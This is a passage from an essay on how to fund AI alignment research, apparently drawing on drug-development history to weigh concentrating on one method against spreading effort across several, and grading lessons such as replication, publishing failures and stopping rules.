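AI may also make extra lines of work much cheaper to pursue. If AI agents cut the cost of a first test of an idea from $500,000 to $50,000, a funder with $5 million could test 100 ideas instead of ten. Drug companies can't shorten a long trial in patients this way. But cheaper tests don't guarantee better hypotheses, as the AI-designed drugs that still failed in phase 2 suggest. And if every group uses the same model to think of ideas and check them, they will also share that model's blind spots.

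### Concentrating or spreading

The best argument for concentrating is that people and time are scarce. In Kitcher's model, a community of four chemists should all use the better method, and some alignment agendas have only a few researchers. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. If so, alignment researchers may not get the second try that Alzheimer's researchers got after a failure.

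A deadline doesn't always favour putting everyone on one method. Suppose the favourite method has a 40% chance of working, an independent alternative has a 20% chance, and each takes a full team two years. With four years, the team can try one after the other, for a 52% chance that at least one works. With only two years, it has to choose one or split up. If halving the staff halves each method's chance, splitting up gives a 28% chance that at least one works, compared with 40% for the favourite alone. If each half-team keeps 80% of the full team's chance, splitting up gives 43%, which is slightly better. The choice depends on how much a method's chance falls when its team is halved, and nobody has good data on that for alignment.

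The case for spreading research across different techniques is strongest when the existing ones share a weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a condition that would make them all fail. Adding a technique that works 95% of the time otherwise, but never under that condition, leaves a 10% chance that the condition arises and every technique fails. Adding one that works half the time, whether or not the condition arises, cuts that chance to 5%. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons.

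Companies already have good reasons to pay for methods that improve their products, so outside funders can add more variety by paying for other work. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues named three areas that companies had little incentive to study: deliberately misaligned models for experiments, the safety of interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others offered up to $10 million for research on interacting systems.

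Each argument is right about a different stage of research. The first tests of rival ideas are cheap and informative, so a field that doesn't know which idea is best should run many of them. Large teams make more sense once a method has beaten simpler ones at a practical task. Coefficient says that most of its AI teams hedge across different arrival dates for powerful AI, while another team plans for an early arrival. Hedging across dates is sensible, but it isn't the same as hedging across methods, because one mistaken assumption could undo projects planned for any date.

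### Lessons, graded by their evidence

The grades below describe how well the evidence supports each lesson, not how much good it would do.

| Lesson | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for independent replication | In a large cancer project, only 40% of positive findings replicated; a fairer comparison cast doubt on an early result favouring SAEs | Strong |
| Publish failures | Drug companies stopped similar projects about twice as often after a rival's failure | Moderate |
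| Map shared assumptions | The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has shown that such maps improve decisions | Moderate |
| Reserve money for rival ideas | Economic models and the testimony of Alzheimer's researchers | Weak to moderate |
| Set stopping rules in advance | A few drug programmes that carried on for too long | Weak |

Replication should be cheaper in alignment than in medicine, because other groups can often reuse public models and data. A useful replication would use a different model as well as a different research team, since a second test on the same model can repeat the same flaw. It should also compare the new method with the simplest alternative.

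Publishing failed research would probably help alignment less than medicine, because alignment researchers already publish many of their failures quickly. Most of the unpublished failures are ones nobody thought worth writing up, so a funder could pay for short reports on them. Some secrecy is justified because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, research on defences against misuse can help attackers get around them.

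Mapping assumptions takes very little effort. A funder could start by asking each group which of the seven conditions above would ruin its project, just as a drug funder could list the findings its projects rely on. Groups may underrate their own weaknesses, so someone without a stake in the method should check the answers.

Reserving money for rival ideas is harder to justify from experience. Most of amyloid's rivals have failed too, and the economic models can't be used to work out how much to set aside. But a modest reserve would be affordable. Five percent of Coefficient's 2026 budget would be about $50 million. Seven of the other 12 funders on Manifund's list each expect to give less than that in 2026.

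The people who choose the rival projects should also be independent of those who choose the main ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants. Jha and colleagues suggest separate groups of reviewers for different ideas of alignment, which would make it harder for reviewers from one school of thought to reject another's proposals.

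The evidence for stopping rules is the weakest, because it is easy to see in hindsight when a project should have ended. A strict rule might also have stopped Merck's anacetrapib trial too early. An alignment team that has no decisive trial to rely on would do better to agree in advance on what would trigger a review. For example, a team starting on SAEs in late 2023 could have agreed to reconsider after six months unless SAEs had beaten a linear probe on at least one practical task.
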